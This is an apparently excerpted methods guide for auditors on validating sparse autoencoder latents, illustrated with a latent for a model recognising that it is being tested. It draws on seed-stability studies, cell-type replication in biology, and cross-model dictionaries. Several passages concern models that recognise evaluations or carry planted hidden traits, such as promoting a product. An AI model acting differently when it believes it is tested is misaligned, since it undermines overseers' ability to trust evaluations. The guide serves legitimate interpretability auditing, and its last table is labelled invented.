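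The comparison that matters is between the latent and baselines on the auditor's own texts. Suppose the candidate has an AUROC of 0.91 on the crossed texts, compared with 0.74 for the best random direction, 0.79 for the best latent from a frozen SAE, and 0.83 for the best latent from an untrained model. The candidate's lead of 0.08 over the untrained model's latent is evidence that it reflects something the model learned. If the untrained model's latent had scored 0.90, the auditor could still use the candidate to sort these texts, but not as evidence that the model recognises tests.

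## Repeat the extraction with new random seeds

A latent can beat every baseline on the auditor's texts and still be an accident of one training run. SAE training starts from random numbers, and different ones produce a different dictionary. To check for this, the auditor retrains only the SAE, keeping the language model, layer, text and settings fixed, and looks for the candidate in the new dictionary. Biologists similarly cluster the same cells several times and compare the results, as Dune does. Retraining with a new seed tests only the SAE, so it can't reveal a flaw in the training text, just as clustering the same cells again can't reveal that the laboratory mishandled the tissue.

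### How much of the dictionary changes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another. They counted a latent as shared if comparing encoder vectors and comparing decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, and two with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each were not shared with any of the other eight.

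Some of the latents without a partner had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its nominal partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words. An auditor with only the first SAE would have had no reason to doubt the latent.

Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with more active latents, and more overlap after longer training. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also reports less overlap at larger sizes, with 91.8% of latents matched in a dictionary of 512 but only 54.5% in one of 32,768. The larger SAE also had twice as many latents active at a time, which may explain part of the drop.

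Public SAEs are not always a substitute for retraining. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. If a latent appears in two of those SAEs, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

### The reappearance rate

A comparison of two runs can't distinguish a latent that nearly always reappears from one that did so by luck. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at each token. They chose one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other 95. The reappearance rate of latent $i$ is

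$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j\,\cos\!\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)},\,\mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\right)\ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)}$ is the latent's decoder vector in the anchor, $\mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}$ is the decoder vector of latent $j$ in run $k$, and $N$ is 95. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the closest latent in a run has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and 0 otherwise. A latent with a match in 70 of the 95 runs has a rate of 0.74.

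The average rate was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if its rate was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. They also compared SAE designs on the same layer, with these results:

| SAE design | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each latent) | 58 | 0.88 | 3.4% | 62% |
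| TopK (keeps only the strongest latents) | 32 | 0.86 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 9.8% | 52% |

The ReLU design was by far the most stable but gave the worst reconstruction. With longer training, the unstable share of the TopK dictionary fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Stable and unstable latents also responded to different things. Labels for unstable latents typically concerned spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while stable ones had labels such as "reflexive pronouns" or the phrase "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart 88% of the time. An auditor can therefore use a label to make a rough first guess at whether a latent is stable, though an unstable latent can have a label that sounds like a general concept.

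To see which latents mattered, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of them from the reconstruction and passed the result back to GPT-2. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Even so, removing the unstable latents did far less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions.

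This result is an average over ordinary web text, where a latent that detects safety tests would rarely be active. Removing such a latent would hardly change the average loss, even if it controlled what the model did during a test. So an auditor shouldn't dismiss an unstable candidate on this evidence alone.

### Matching latents between runs

The auditor has to decide what counts as the same latent. Paulo and Belrose used one-to-one matching, which gives every latent a different partner and maximizes total similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues paired each latent with its best match, so several latents could have the same partner. The choice made little difference in either study. In Gerasimov and colleagues' data, the sets of matched latents from the two methods overlapped by 98%.

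Finding a candidate's best match takes much less compute than one-to-one matching. An auditor with one candidate only has to compare it with each decoder vector in the new dictionary, whereas EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, needed eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory to match 131,000 latents one-to-one. But the best match can hide splitting, because several narrow latents could all match one general latent in the next run. If the candidate has siblings, one-to-one matching is safer.

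EleutherAI chose the 0.7 limit because it excluded over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder vectors had different partners. The limit is still loose, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Two latents from different runs could each match the candidate and still be perpendicular to each other, so the auditor should also compare the matches with one another.

Two latents with similar decoder vectors can still activate differently, because activation depends on the encoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn a latent whose decoder vector matches a concept but which almost never activates, because other latents respond more strongly. The auditor should therefore run both SAEs on the same held-out text and calculate the correlation between the two latents' activations across tokens.

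In practice, the two kinds of match usually agree. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with three seeds on Pythia 70M. Stable latents had a median correlation of 0.90 with their best matches and 0.03 or less with their second-best matches. The held-out text has to be long enough to measure this correlation. Lim and colleagues required at least 100 activations, which would take ten million tokens for a latent active on one token in 100,000. A test latent would reach 100 activations much sooner on texts that contain many tests.

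The similarity also needs a null value. For $m$ random directions in $n$ dimensions, the best match to a given direction has a cosine of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m-\ln(4\pi\ln m)}{n}}$$

With 16,384 latents in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the chance level is about 0.14, so a single match at 0.7 is far above chance. The chance level matters more when a researcher reports the average similarity of two whole dictionaries. An average of 0.30 would be about twice the chance level here, but chance alone would produce it in the 128-dimensional model that Liu studied in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Liu's more exact version of the calculation came within 0.03% of measured values.

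Learned dictionaries are less evenly spread than random ones, so Lim and colleagues also used a stricter null. They randomly rotated one dictionary, which kept the angles between its latents but removed any relationship with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no latent had a match above 0.7. For correlations in activity, the auditor can use the second-best match as the null, or an unrelated latent that is active equally often.

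### Training until latents reappear

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately long before its latents become reproducible. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) reports that in low-compute training runs, reconstruction seemed to have settled while similarity between seeds was still within 1.5% of the null. Longer training raised the similarity of the decoder vectors, but agreement in activity lagged behind. In Liu's 128-dimensional model, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

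The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a version trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the fraction of latents shared with the 500-million-token version, by Paulo and Belrose's strict definition, rose from 2% to 17% to 29%, although reconstruction was already close to that version's at 25 million tokens.

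These figures may overstate how well the extraction repeats with new seeds, because Ghosh and colleagues varied the data but not the seed. In two of their three printed examples of matched latents, both latents have the same position in their lists, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random numbers.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on more and more data will converge on the same latents under certain conditions. Two of these conditions are hard to meet: training must find the best possible solution, and that solution must be unique except for the order of the latents. In a 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to failure to meet the first condition, because the SAE's loss has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve.

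Published stability rates vary too much for an auditor to rely on one from another study. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable in an SAE on layer 3 of Pythia 70M. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied the same layer of the same model and found that three seeds shared fewer than 2% of latents. They used a stricter definition of stability and a dictionary twice as large. The definition doesn't explain the whole difference, since the average best match was also lower, at most 0.32 compared with 0.79.

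Most of these rates are probably also too high. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order, which probably makes latents easier to match. To test whether a candidate would reappear in an independent extraction, an auditor should shuffle the training text as well as change the seed.

### How many runs to train

If a candidate's true reappearance rate were 0.8, the chance of it reappearing in 14 new runs in a row would be $0.8^{14}$, or 4.4%. Reappearing in all 14 therefore rules out a rate of 0.8 or lower at 95% confidence. The table gives the number of new runs, excluding the original SAE, needed to rule out other rates if the candidate reappears in every run.

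| Rate to rule out | Runs if all match | Runs if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or lower | 5 | 8 |
| 0.8 or lower | 14 | 22 |
| 0.9 or lower | 29 | 46 |
| 0.95 or lower | 59 | 93 |

At about twelve hours per SAE, 14 runs would take a week on one GPU and 59 would take a month. For most audits, 14 is a reasonable choice. The auditor should fix the number in advance, because adding runs after a failure requires a different calculation.

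One set of runs can test every candidate from the same layer, but testing many candidates means some may pass by luck. If 100 candidates each have a true reappearance rate of 0.8, about four would reappear in all 14 runs.

An auditor who can't do any retraining can estimate a latent's stability from a single SAE. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on six easily computed measurements, and it distinguished stable latents from unstable ones with an AUROC of 0.87. The most useful single measurement was how close a latent lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Latents with closer neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 its AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing, until the researchers rescaled the measurements, which raised it to 0.77. The classifier is good enough for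 choosing which candidates to test by retraining, but not for justifying citing one in an audit.

### Artifacts and alternative descriptions

A candidate that fails to reappear might be an artifact of training. It might also be one of several valid descriptions of something the model really represents, just as a map's axes can run north and east or northeast and northwest.

Gerasimov and colleagues' best evidence for artifacts comes from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random parameters. Few of the latents were stable across seeds, yet many had labels with high scores. Checking whether latents reappear therefore revealed a problem that the label scores did not. The same check would also catch the frozen-decoder SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues built. Those SAEs had good probing scores, but their latents would match across two seeds no better than chance.

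Other results suggest that unstable latents from different runs are alternative descriptions of similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the subspaces of unstable latents, meaning all the directions that combinations of those latents can produce. The main dimensions of one run's subspace closely approximated the unstable latents in other runs, even though the individual latents didn't match.

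An artificial example shows how this can happen. The researchers generated activations from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The planes recovered in different runs matched better than chance would predict, but the latents divided the plane differently.

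Spare capacity can have the same effect. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 160 latents on data built from 80 directions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the SAEs scored 0.95 against the true directions but only 0.77 against each other. Each run found good versions of the true directions but used its extra latents differently.

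For real models, the subspace result is weak evidence about any single latent. The unstable latents effectively occupied 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable ones, so they are not spread evenly through the space. But a completely random direction would have about 59% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that some latents may be unstable for other reasons, so an auditor has to test the particular candidate.

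A stable latent can still have the wrong label. All the runs learn from the same model and text, so a latent for a benchmark's template can reappear in every run. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between agreement across seeds and recovery of the true directions in artificial data, but each data point was a whole dictionary, so the correlation is weak evidence about any single latent.

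### What to do when a concept fails

If the candidate doesn't reappear, the auditor can test whether a small group of latents does the same job in each new run:

1. In each new dictionary, use the labelling texts to choose a few latents, say ten, that are closest to the candidate in direction or activity.
2. Calculate how much of the candidate's squared length lies in the subspace that they span. Ten directions chosen blindly in 768 dimensions would contain 1.3% of it, but the ten closest of 16,384 random directions would contain about 14%. The second figure is the right null, because the auditor chose the latents for their closeness.
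3. Train a probe on the strengths of those latents and measure its AUROC on the test texts. Compare it with the candidate's own score, and with that of a probe on ten unrelated latents.

Suppose the candidate reappears in only 3 of 14 runs and has an AUROC of 0.91. If the group reaches about 0.90 in every run, the auditor can report that the layer reliably contains information that separates tests from other texts. That claim should be about the group, since no single latent represents the concept across runs. If the groups do no better than their nulls, the auditor should drop the candidate.

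Pooling runs can also produce a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates. After brief further training, the SAE built from these latents explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its labels scored slightly higher (0.85 versus 0.82), as did its best latents on probing (0.67 versus 0.66). The further training made some latents less stable again.

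Other methods change the training. Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a calculation that finds the best strengths for each activation vector separately. This raised the similarity of dictionaries from different seeds by 17.6% over the average of six SAE designs. Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on large weights, which raised the shared fraction from under 2% to about 35% of the latents that remained in use. But about 90% of latents fell out of use, and the researchers suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have had much the same effect.

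Selecting for stability can remove the concept an auditor is looking for. A latent that reappears in 3 of 14 runs would rank low in a pool, and a penalty that eliminates weakly used latents could remove one that is active only during tests. An auditor who pools runs to investigate a particular concept should keep every latent related to it, however rarely it reappears, and report each latent's reappearance rate with the results.

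## Look for the concept in other data, methods and models

A latent that reappears with every new seed may still depend on the training text, the method or the model, which all stayed fixed. The next check is to change them. Biologists do the equivalent when they look for one laboratory's cell types in another laboratory's data, where the animals, equipment and clustering all differ.

### How MetaNeighbor works

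Crow, Paul and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data*, introduced a method for this called MetaNeighbor. It needs several datasets whose cells already have labels:

1. Choose a set of genes and calculate how strongly each pair of cells correlates across them, including pairs from different datasets. Rank the correlations and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. These are the link strengths.
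2. Hide the labels of one dataset.
3. Score each of its cells for a type, such as neurons. The score is the share of the cell's total link strength that goes to labelled neurons in the other datasets.
4. Calculate the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random neuron in the hidden dataset scores above a random cell of another type from the same dataset.
5. Repeat with each dataset hidden in turn, and average the results.

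For example, a cell with link strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 to two labelled neurons, and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 to three other cells, scores 1.7/3.0, or 0.57. Dividing by the total stops a cell that resembles everything from scoring high for every type. The fourth step compares cells only within the hidden dataset, so if one laboratory's equipment lowers all its scores equally, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same.

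Crow and colleagues first separated neurons from other brain cells in eight datasets with 13,928 cells. Randomly chosen sets of genes gave an average AUROC of 0.80. Neurons differ from other cells in so many genes that almost any sample of genes can separate them, so an AUROC of 0.80 on this task does not show that an analyst's chosen genes are better than random ones.

A harder test used interneurons, which are mostly inhibitory cells with local connections. Three studies had proposed 45 subtypes between them. Two had found theirs by clustering, 16 in one and 23 in the other. The third had picked out six by genetic labelling and studied their shape and electrical behaviour. Crow and colleagues looked for pairs of subtypes that were each other's best match or had an AUROC of at least 0.95. By this standard, 24 of the 45 subtypes had evidence of replication, and they formed 11 groups.

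All six types from the third study had a match, which is the most convincing part of the result because those types did not come from clustering. Crow and colleagues call their estimates for the other types optimistic, since the original studies defined most clusters by gene expression, which MetaNeighbor also uses. The 21 unmatched subtypes may be over-split clusters, or the other studies may have collected too few of those cells.

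### Two atlases of the mouse brain

French, Suresh and Gillis (2025), in *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain*, applied MetaNeighbor on a much larger scale, to two atlases. One has over 4 million whole cells in 5,322 clusters, and the other has 4.4 million cell nuclei in 5,030. The table shows how well different kinds of evidence distinguished a cluster's cells, first from all other cells and then from those in the most similar cluster.

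| Evidence | AUROC against all cells | AUROC against the closest rival |
|---|---|---|
| A few marker genes, within one atlas | 0.93–0.95 | 0.27–0.28 |
| 3,534 variable genes, between atlases | Above 0.95 for almost every cluster | 0.60–0.63 |

The scores in the first column look excellent because the closest rival hardly affects them. With 5,000 clusters of equal size, the rival supplies one in 5,000 of the comparisons, so a cluster that was indistinguishable from its rival but perfectly distinct from everything else would still have an AUROC of 0.9999. The marker genes' scores below 0.5 are partly a result of the method, because French and colleagues chose each cluster's rival by taking the other cluster that scored highest on those genes. Still, only about 300 clusters in each atlas scored highest on their own markers.

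French and colleagues found 2,009 pairs in which each cluster was the other's best match, covering about 40% of the clusters in each atlas. If best matches were assigned at random, the expected number of such pairs would be one. But reciprocal matches can also arise by luck within a family of similar clusters. Suppose each atlas divides the same family into ten clusters, and the two sets of boundaries are unrelated. Each cluster then has a one in ten chance of being the best match of its own best match, so on average one pair in the family will be reciprocal. The nearest-rival scores suggest some of this ambiguity, since even the reciprocal pairs averaged only a little over 0.65.

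Better evidence came from the cells' locations, which neither the clustering nor the matching had used. French and colleagues divided the brain into 19 regions and checked where most of each cluster's cells came from. The region was the same for 80.8% of the reciprocal pairs and 31.6% of the pairs matched by marker genes. Similar cells often live in the same region, so this supports the match between families more than the match between individual clusters. Distances give more specific evidence for individual matches, since the centres of two matched clusters were 0.43 mm apart on average, compared with 0.95 mm for the next most similar clusters.

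Some clusters may have had no partner because the other atlas sampled too few of their cells. One atlas contained more cells from the hypothalamus and cortex, and the other had more from the thalamus, midbrain, brainstem and cerebellum.

### A wrong match between species

Matching gets harder as the datasets become less alike. *Comparative cellular analysis of motor cortex in human, marmoset and mouse* (Bakken, Jorstad and colleagues, 2021) reports that the most distinct interneuron types had an average AUROC of 0.99 within a species and 0.88 across species. For closely related types, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.50, which is chance.

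A shared name can make a wrong match look obvious. Atlases of primate brains list two subclasses of interneuron called Pax6 and Sncg, while mouse atlases list only Sncg. In *The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass*, Werner, Suresh and colleagues (2026) compared eight mouse datasets with several primate ones and found that nearly all the mouse clusters labelled Sncg match the primate Pax6 subclass. The mouse clusters closest to primate Sncg had mostly been labelled Vip. Someone who matched the subclasses by name would have wrongly concluded that the two Sncg subclasses are the same and that mice lack Pax6 cells.

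The confusion came from naming subclasses after single genes. The gene *SNCG* is a strong marker of the mouse subclass, but in primates it is more active in a different branch of interneurons. When Werner and colleagues combined as few as ten marker genes per subclass, the expected matches reappeared.

In this case, measurements other than gene expression, namely electrical recordings and positions in the tissue, did not clearly separate the subclasses. Werner and colleagues therefore argue that replication across datasets and species should be the first benchmark for a cell type, with other kinds of measurement coming later. That is reasonable when the other measurements are too coarse, but the same bias in gene expression data could have produced every match.

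### Three tests for a match between latents

These results suggest a standard for claiming that a latent in one dictionary corresponds to a latent in another.

1. **Reciprocal best match.** Each latent should be the other's closest match. Two latents that merely share the label "evaluation" may be no more alike than the two Sncg subclasses.
2. **Nearest rival.** The candidate should fit its match clearly better than it fits the runner-up. Choose the match and the runner-up on one set of texts. On a second set, collect texts that activate only one of them, and calculate how well the candidate's strength separates the two groups.
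3. **Evidence not used in the match.** If the auditor matched the latents by their activity, the check could be a label that someone wrote for each without seeing the other, or the model's own answer when asked whether a text is a test.

Suppose the test latent's best match in another dictionary responds to tests of AI models, and the runner-up responds to school exams. The test latent might separate the best match's texts from random web pages with an AUROC of 0.97, but from the runner-up's texts with an AUROC of only 0.60. The auditor could then say that both dictionaries contain something to do with tests or exams, but not that both represent tests of the model.

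A low score against the nearest rival can also mean that the other SAE split the concept in two. If merging the match with that rival loses no predictive power, the auditor should merge them and compare the candidate with the next rival.

### SAEs trained on other text

An SAE learns a latent only if that latent improves the reconstruction often enough. Suppose a latent for tests would reduce the squared error by 5 units at every token where it is active. If it is active on one token in 100 of the training text, the average reduction is 0.05 units per token. If it is active on one in a million, the average is 0.000005, and the SAE will probably use the latent for something else. Changing the training text can therefore change the dictionary more than changing the seed does, even for the same model.

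Differences in text are easy to confuse with differences in the amount of training. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired latents from different SAEs and discarded doubtful pairs. They typically kept 20–30% of the pairs from public SAEs, but only 2–4% from SAEs they had trained themselves. They attribute the drop to shorter training (100 million tokens compared with about 8 billion), but the text also came from a different collection, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

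To test how much a candidate concept depends on the SAE's training text, an auditor can train several SAEs on a second collection of text of the same size, with the same layer and settings. This collection should contain about as many tests as the first, but the tests should come from other benchmarks and the chat logs from other products. Because the model is the same, the auditor can compare decoder vectors directly, as with SAEs trained from new seeds.

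The runs with new seeds serve as a baseline. If the candidate reappeared in 13 of 14 of those runs but appears in only 2 of 14 runs on the new text, it depends on something in the original collection. The auditor can identify it by removing one source at a time and retraining. If a latent disappears when a single family of benchmarks is missing, its label should include that family's name. However, if the new collection contains hardly any tests, the candidate's absence is uninformative because there were too few examples to learn it from.

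### Probes and models that describe activations

All SAEs share assumptions, such as that a few latents are enough to describe any token. A probe relies on different assumptions because it is a single direction chosen to separate labelled examples. Agreement between an SAE and a probe is therefore useful evidence, but comparing their directions is a poor way to measure that agreement.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used an existing method to find directions in Llama 3.1 8B for sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to make things up, without using an SAE. They then compared each direction with 131,072 latents from a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that learns one list of latents for two models at once. The closest latent had a cosine similarity of 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for making things up. Random directions would reach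 about 0.07 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so these similarities are well above chance but far below the 0.7 that researchers use to match latents between seeds. The best latent for sycophancy accounts for only 14% of the direction's squared length ($0.38^2$).

Yet the crosscoder did contain information about sycophancy. Jiralerspong and Bricken took the shared latents closest to the Llama direction and combined those latents' decoder vectors for the other model, Qwen3 8B. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made it very sycophantic too. A direction from a probe can therefore be a mixture of many latents, none of which has to resemble it.

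The auditor should compare how the methods classify fresh texts, looking at their errors as well as their overall agreement. Suppose a latent and a probe each classify 90% of texts correctly. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on 1% of texts and agree on 82%. If they agree on 96%, they must both be wrong on 8%, which means they share most of their mistakes. If those shared mistakes are nearly all formal exam questions, both methods are probably tracking formality.

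The probe and the latent are likely to share mistakes if the auditor trained the probe on the texts that suggested the latent's label. The probe should have its own training texts, preferably written by someone else and balanced for wording, length and the other factors in the crossed design.

A third method is to use a model that describes activations in words. Activations contain a lot of information about the text itself, so the describing model could infer that the text is a benchmark question and guess that the studied model recognized it as one. To check for this, the auditor can give only the text to an ordinary language model and request the same kind of description. If its descriptions mention tests just as often, the descriptions of the activations add no evidence that the studied model recognized the test. The auditor should also word the request neutrally, because a question like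 "Does the model think this is a test?" makes a yes more likely.

### Shared concepts across models

Researchers can't directly compare the directions of latents from two models, because the models may have different numbers of dimensions, and even when the numbers are equal, the axes mean different things. They therefore start by running the same text through both models and comparing the latents' activity.

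Lan and colleagues paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activity correlated with it most strongly, without requiring the match to be mutual. They removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space, pairs whose top five tokens had no word in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

They then tested whether the remaining latents had similar arrangements in the two models. One measure finds the rotation and stretching that best line up two sets of decoder vectors, and scores a perfect fit as 1. Between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they shuffled the pairs. A second measure, which compares distances between latents, gave only 0.195, though this was also far above its shuffled value. Latents for emotions and calendar terms lined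 up well in several models.

This is good evidence that the models organise some concepts in similar ways, but weak evidence about any single pair. The scores describe whole groups and leave out the 80% of pairs that Lan and colleagues discarded. They also used only 22,500 tokens to pair latents in the Gemma models. A latent active on one token in 10,000 would activate about twice in that sample, so its best match would be mostly luck.

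More recently, *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four small models from different families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but latent 500, for example, is supposed to mean the same thing in all of them. Half the time, training selects the active latents using all four models jointly, and the other half it uses only one model. Each decoder is also trained to reconstruct its own model's activations from the other models' latents.

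The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. The activity of its latents correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as the activity of latents that were trained separately and then matched. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports similar overlap with a different design that first translates every model's activations into a common space. On the same input, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 most active latents, even when one of the models had not been used to train the SAE.

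Ognev and colleagues found that the meaning of latents was more consistent between models than their function. Three measures of how well a label describes a latent's activity had correlations above 0.9 between models. A fourth measure, which concerns the latent's effect on the output, had a correlation of 0.37. So a label that holds in one model is likely to hold in another, but the second model may use the latent differently. An auditor therefore can't rely on evidence from one model to claim that another model uses the latent.

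Some of the agreement also comes from the training itself, which rewards the models for activating the same latents. To address this objection, Ognev and colleagues fix the shared latents and then attach new models. But they train each new encoder to follow the latents that the original models choose, much as one would train a probe. The result shows that the new model's activations contain the information, but not that an SAE trained on that model alone would learn the same units.

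One of their experiments is a useful template for an auditor. They took 13 families of concepts reported by other researchers and wrote eight matched pairs of texts for each. They accepted a latent only if it responded in the right direction in all four models and its strongest activations on separate text matched the concept. Most candidates failed, often because they tracked a related topic. The researchers show six that passed. Requiring a latent to pass in every model is stricter than averaging across models, which would let three good matches hide a failure in the fourth.

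### When a concept appears in only one model

A candidate that has no match in other models may be an artifact. Models learn from similar text, so a concept that helps predict text should be useful to all of them. Li and colleagues found that all twelve models they studied could tell evaluations from real use. If an auditor labeled a latent as representing evaluation and no comparable model had a counterpart, that would be a reason to doubt the label.

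However, an auditor may be looking for a concept that other models lack. A developer might have trained a model to promote a product, or a fault in its training might have taught it to hide something. An auditor who required such a concept to appear in other models would reject the most important findings. Werner and colleagues' second result is a biological parallel. The primate Sncg subclass reappeared in two more primate datasets but had no close equivalent in mice or tree shrews. They had good reason to conclude that it probably evolved in primates, because it replicated so well within that group.

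Failing to find a concept in other models is evidence against it only to the extent that those models should have it and the search would have found it. Suppose, for illustration, that a search of another model finds a match for 60% of real, general concepts and 5% of artifacts. An auditor who starts out 50% confident that a concept is real should rise to about 92% after finding a match and drop to about 30% after finding none. But if the concept would exist only in the audited model, the search would find a match about 5% of the time whether or not the concept is real, so finding none should leave the auditor at 50%.

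In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) look for a model's unusual traits by searching for features absent from other models. They trained a shared dictionary on a panel of four models, then measured how much of a fifth model's activations it could reconstruct. They trained a separate SAE on the remainder. To test the method, they trained versions of Mistral and Qwen to promote a fictional dessert, defend Ptolemy's astronomy, or advocate the worship of the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

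The researchers ranked the leftover latents by how much more active they were on answers showing the planted trait than on other answers. In all six runs, a latent for that trait came first. In an ordinary SAE for Mistral, the best such latent came twelfth, and in a crosscoder it came ninth. The test was easy in that the planted traits appeared in every answer to the audit prompts and the researchers already knew which answers to compare. In a real audit, a hidden trait might be rare, and the auditor might not know which answers to compare.

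Which latents look unusual also depends on the panel. Wu and Che found that the original Qwen model had a group of leftover latents for law-and-order arguments and media restrictions. They point out that all four panel models were trained in the West, and that a panel with models closer to Qwen might have absorbed these latents. Anything the whole panel shares will look normal. If most models can recognise tests, a latent for recognising tests will probably end up in the shared dictionary, so the auditor won't see it among the leftovers.

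Crosscoders can also make a concept look more exclusive or more widely shared than it is. For each latent, researchers compare the lengths of its decoder vectors in models A and B:

$$R = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}^A \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{d}^A \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}^B \rVert}$$

A value near 1 suggests that only model A uses the latent, and 0.5 suggests that both do. But *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that the usual sparsity penalty can make shared latents look specific to one model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports the opposite error when two models' activations differ a lot. Some latents with values between 0.3 and 0.7, which would normally count as shared, had decoder vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions in the two models.

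Jiralerspong and Bricken tried to make concepts exclusive to one model easier to find by reserving some latents for each model. On artificial data, this recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts, and others matched no concept. The design gives a reserved latent no decoder vector in the other model, so finding a concept in a reserved latent is not evidence that the other model lacks it.

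They therefore added a check that doesn't use the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's decoder vector. They then added the original vector to the first model and the translated vector to the second, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. If the translated vector has no comparable effect, the concept is more likely to be exclusive to the first model. A bad map would give the same result, so an auditor should also test the map on concepts that both models are known to have.

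### Checkpoints and fine-tuned versions

Earlier versions of the same model are often the most informative ones to compare. Developers save copies during training, called checkpoints, and usually produce a base model before fine-tuning it to hold conversations. These versions share a tokenizer and number of dimensions, and their activations are usually similar enough to compare directly. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this way to track how evaluation awareness emerged during training.

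Even closely related models differ in their latents. When Lan and colleagues compared Gemma 1 2B with its fine-tuned version, about 50% of the latent pairs passed their filters. For Gemma 2 9B and its fine-tuned version, the average was 22%, not much more than the typical 20% for different models from the same family. Some of these differences come from training the SAEs separately, not from fine-tuning.

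An old dictionary can reconstruct a new version's activations well and still miss a concept that the new version has learned. Ognev and colleagues attached the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to a dictionary they had built from base models, and it reconstructed the activations as well as a dedicated SAE did. But if fine-tuning had introduced a concept that was active on one token in 100,000, missing it would hardly have affected the average reconstruction.

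An auditor can trace a candidate through training by running the same SAE on each checkpoint and training a new probe at each one. The SAE shows whether the candidate's own direction is in use, and the probe shows whether the model has the information in any direction. The AUROCs below, for separating tests from other texts, are invented.

| Checkpoint | Original latent | New probe |
|---|---|---|
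| Base model | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| After training on conversations | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.91 | 0.92 |

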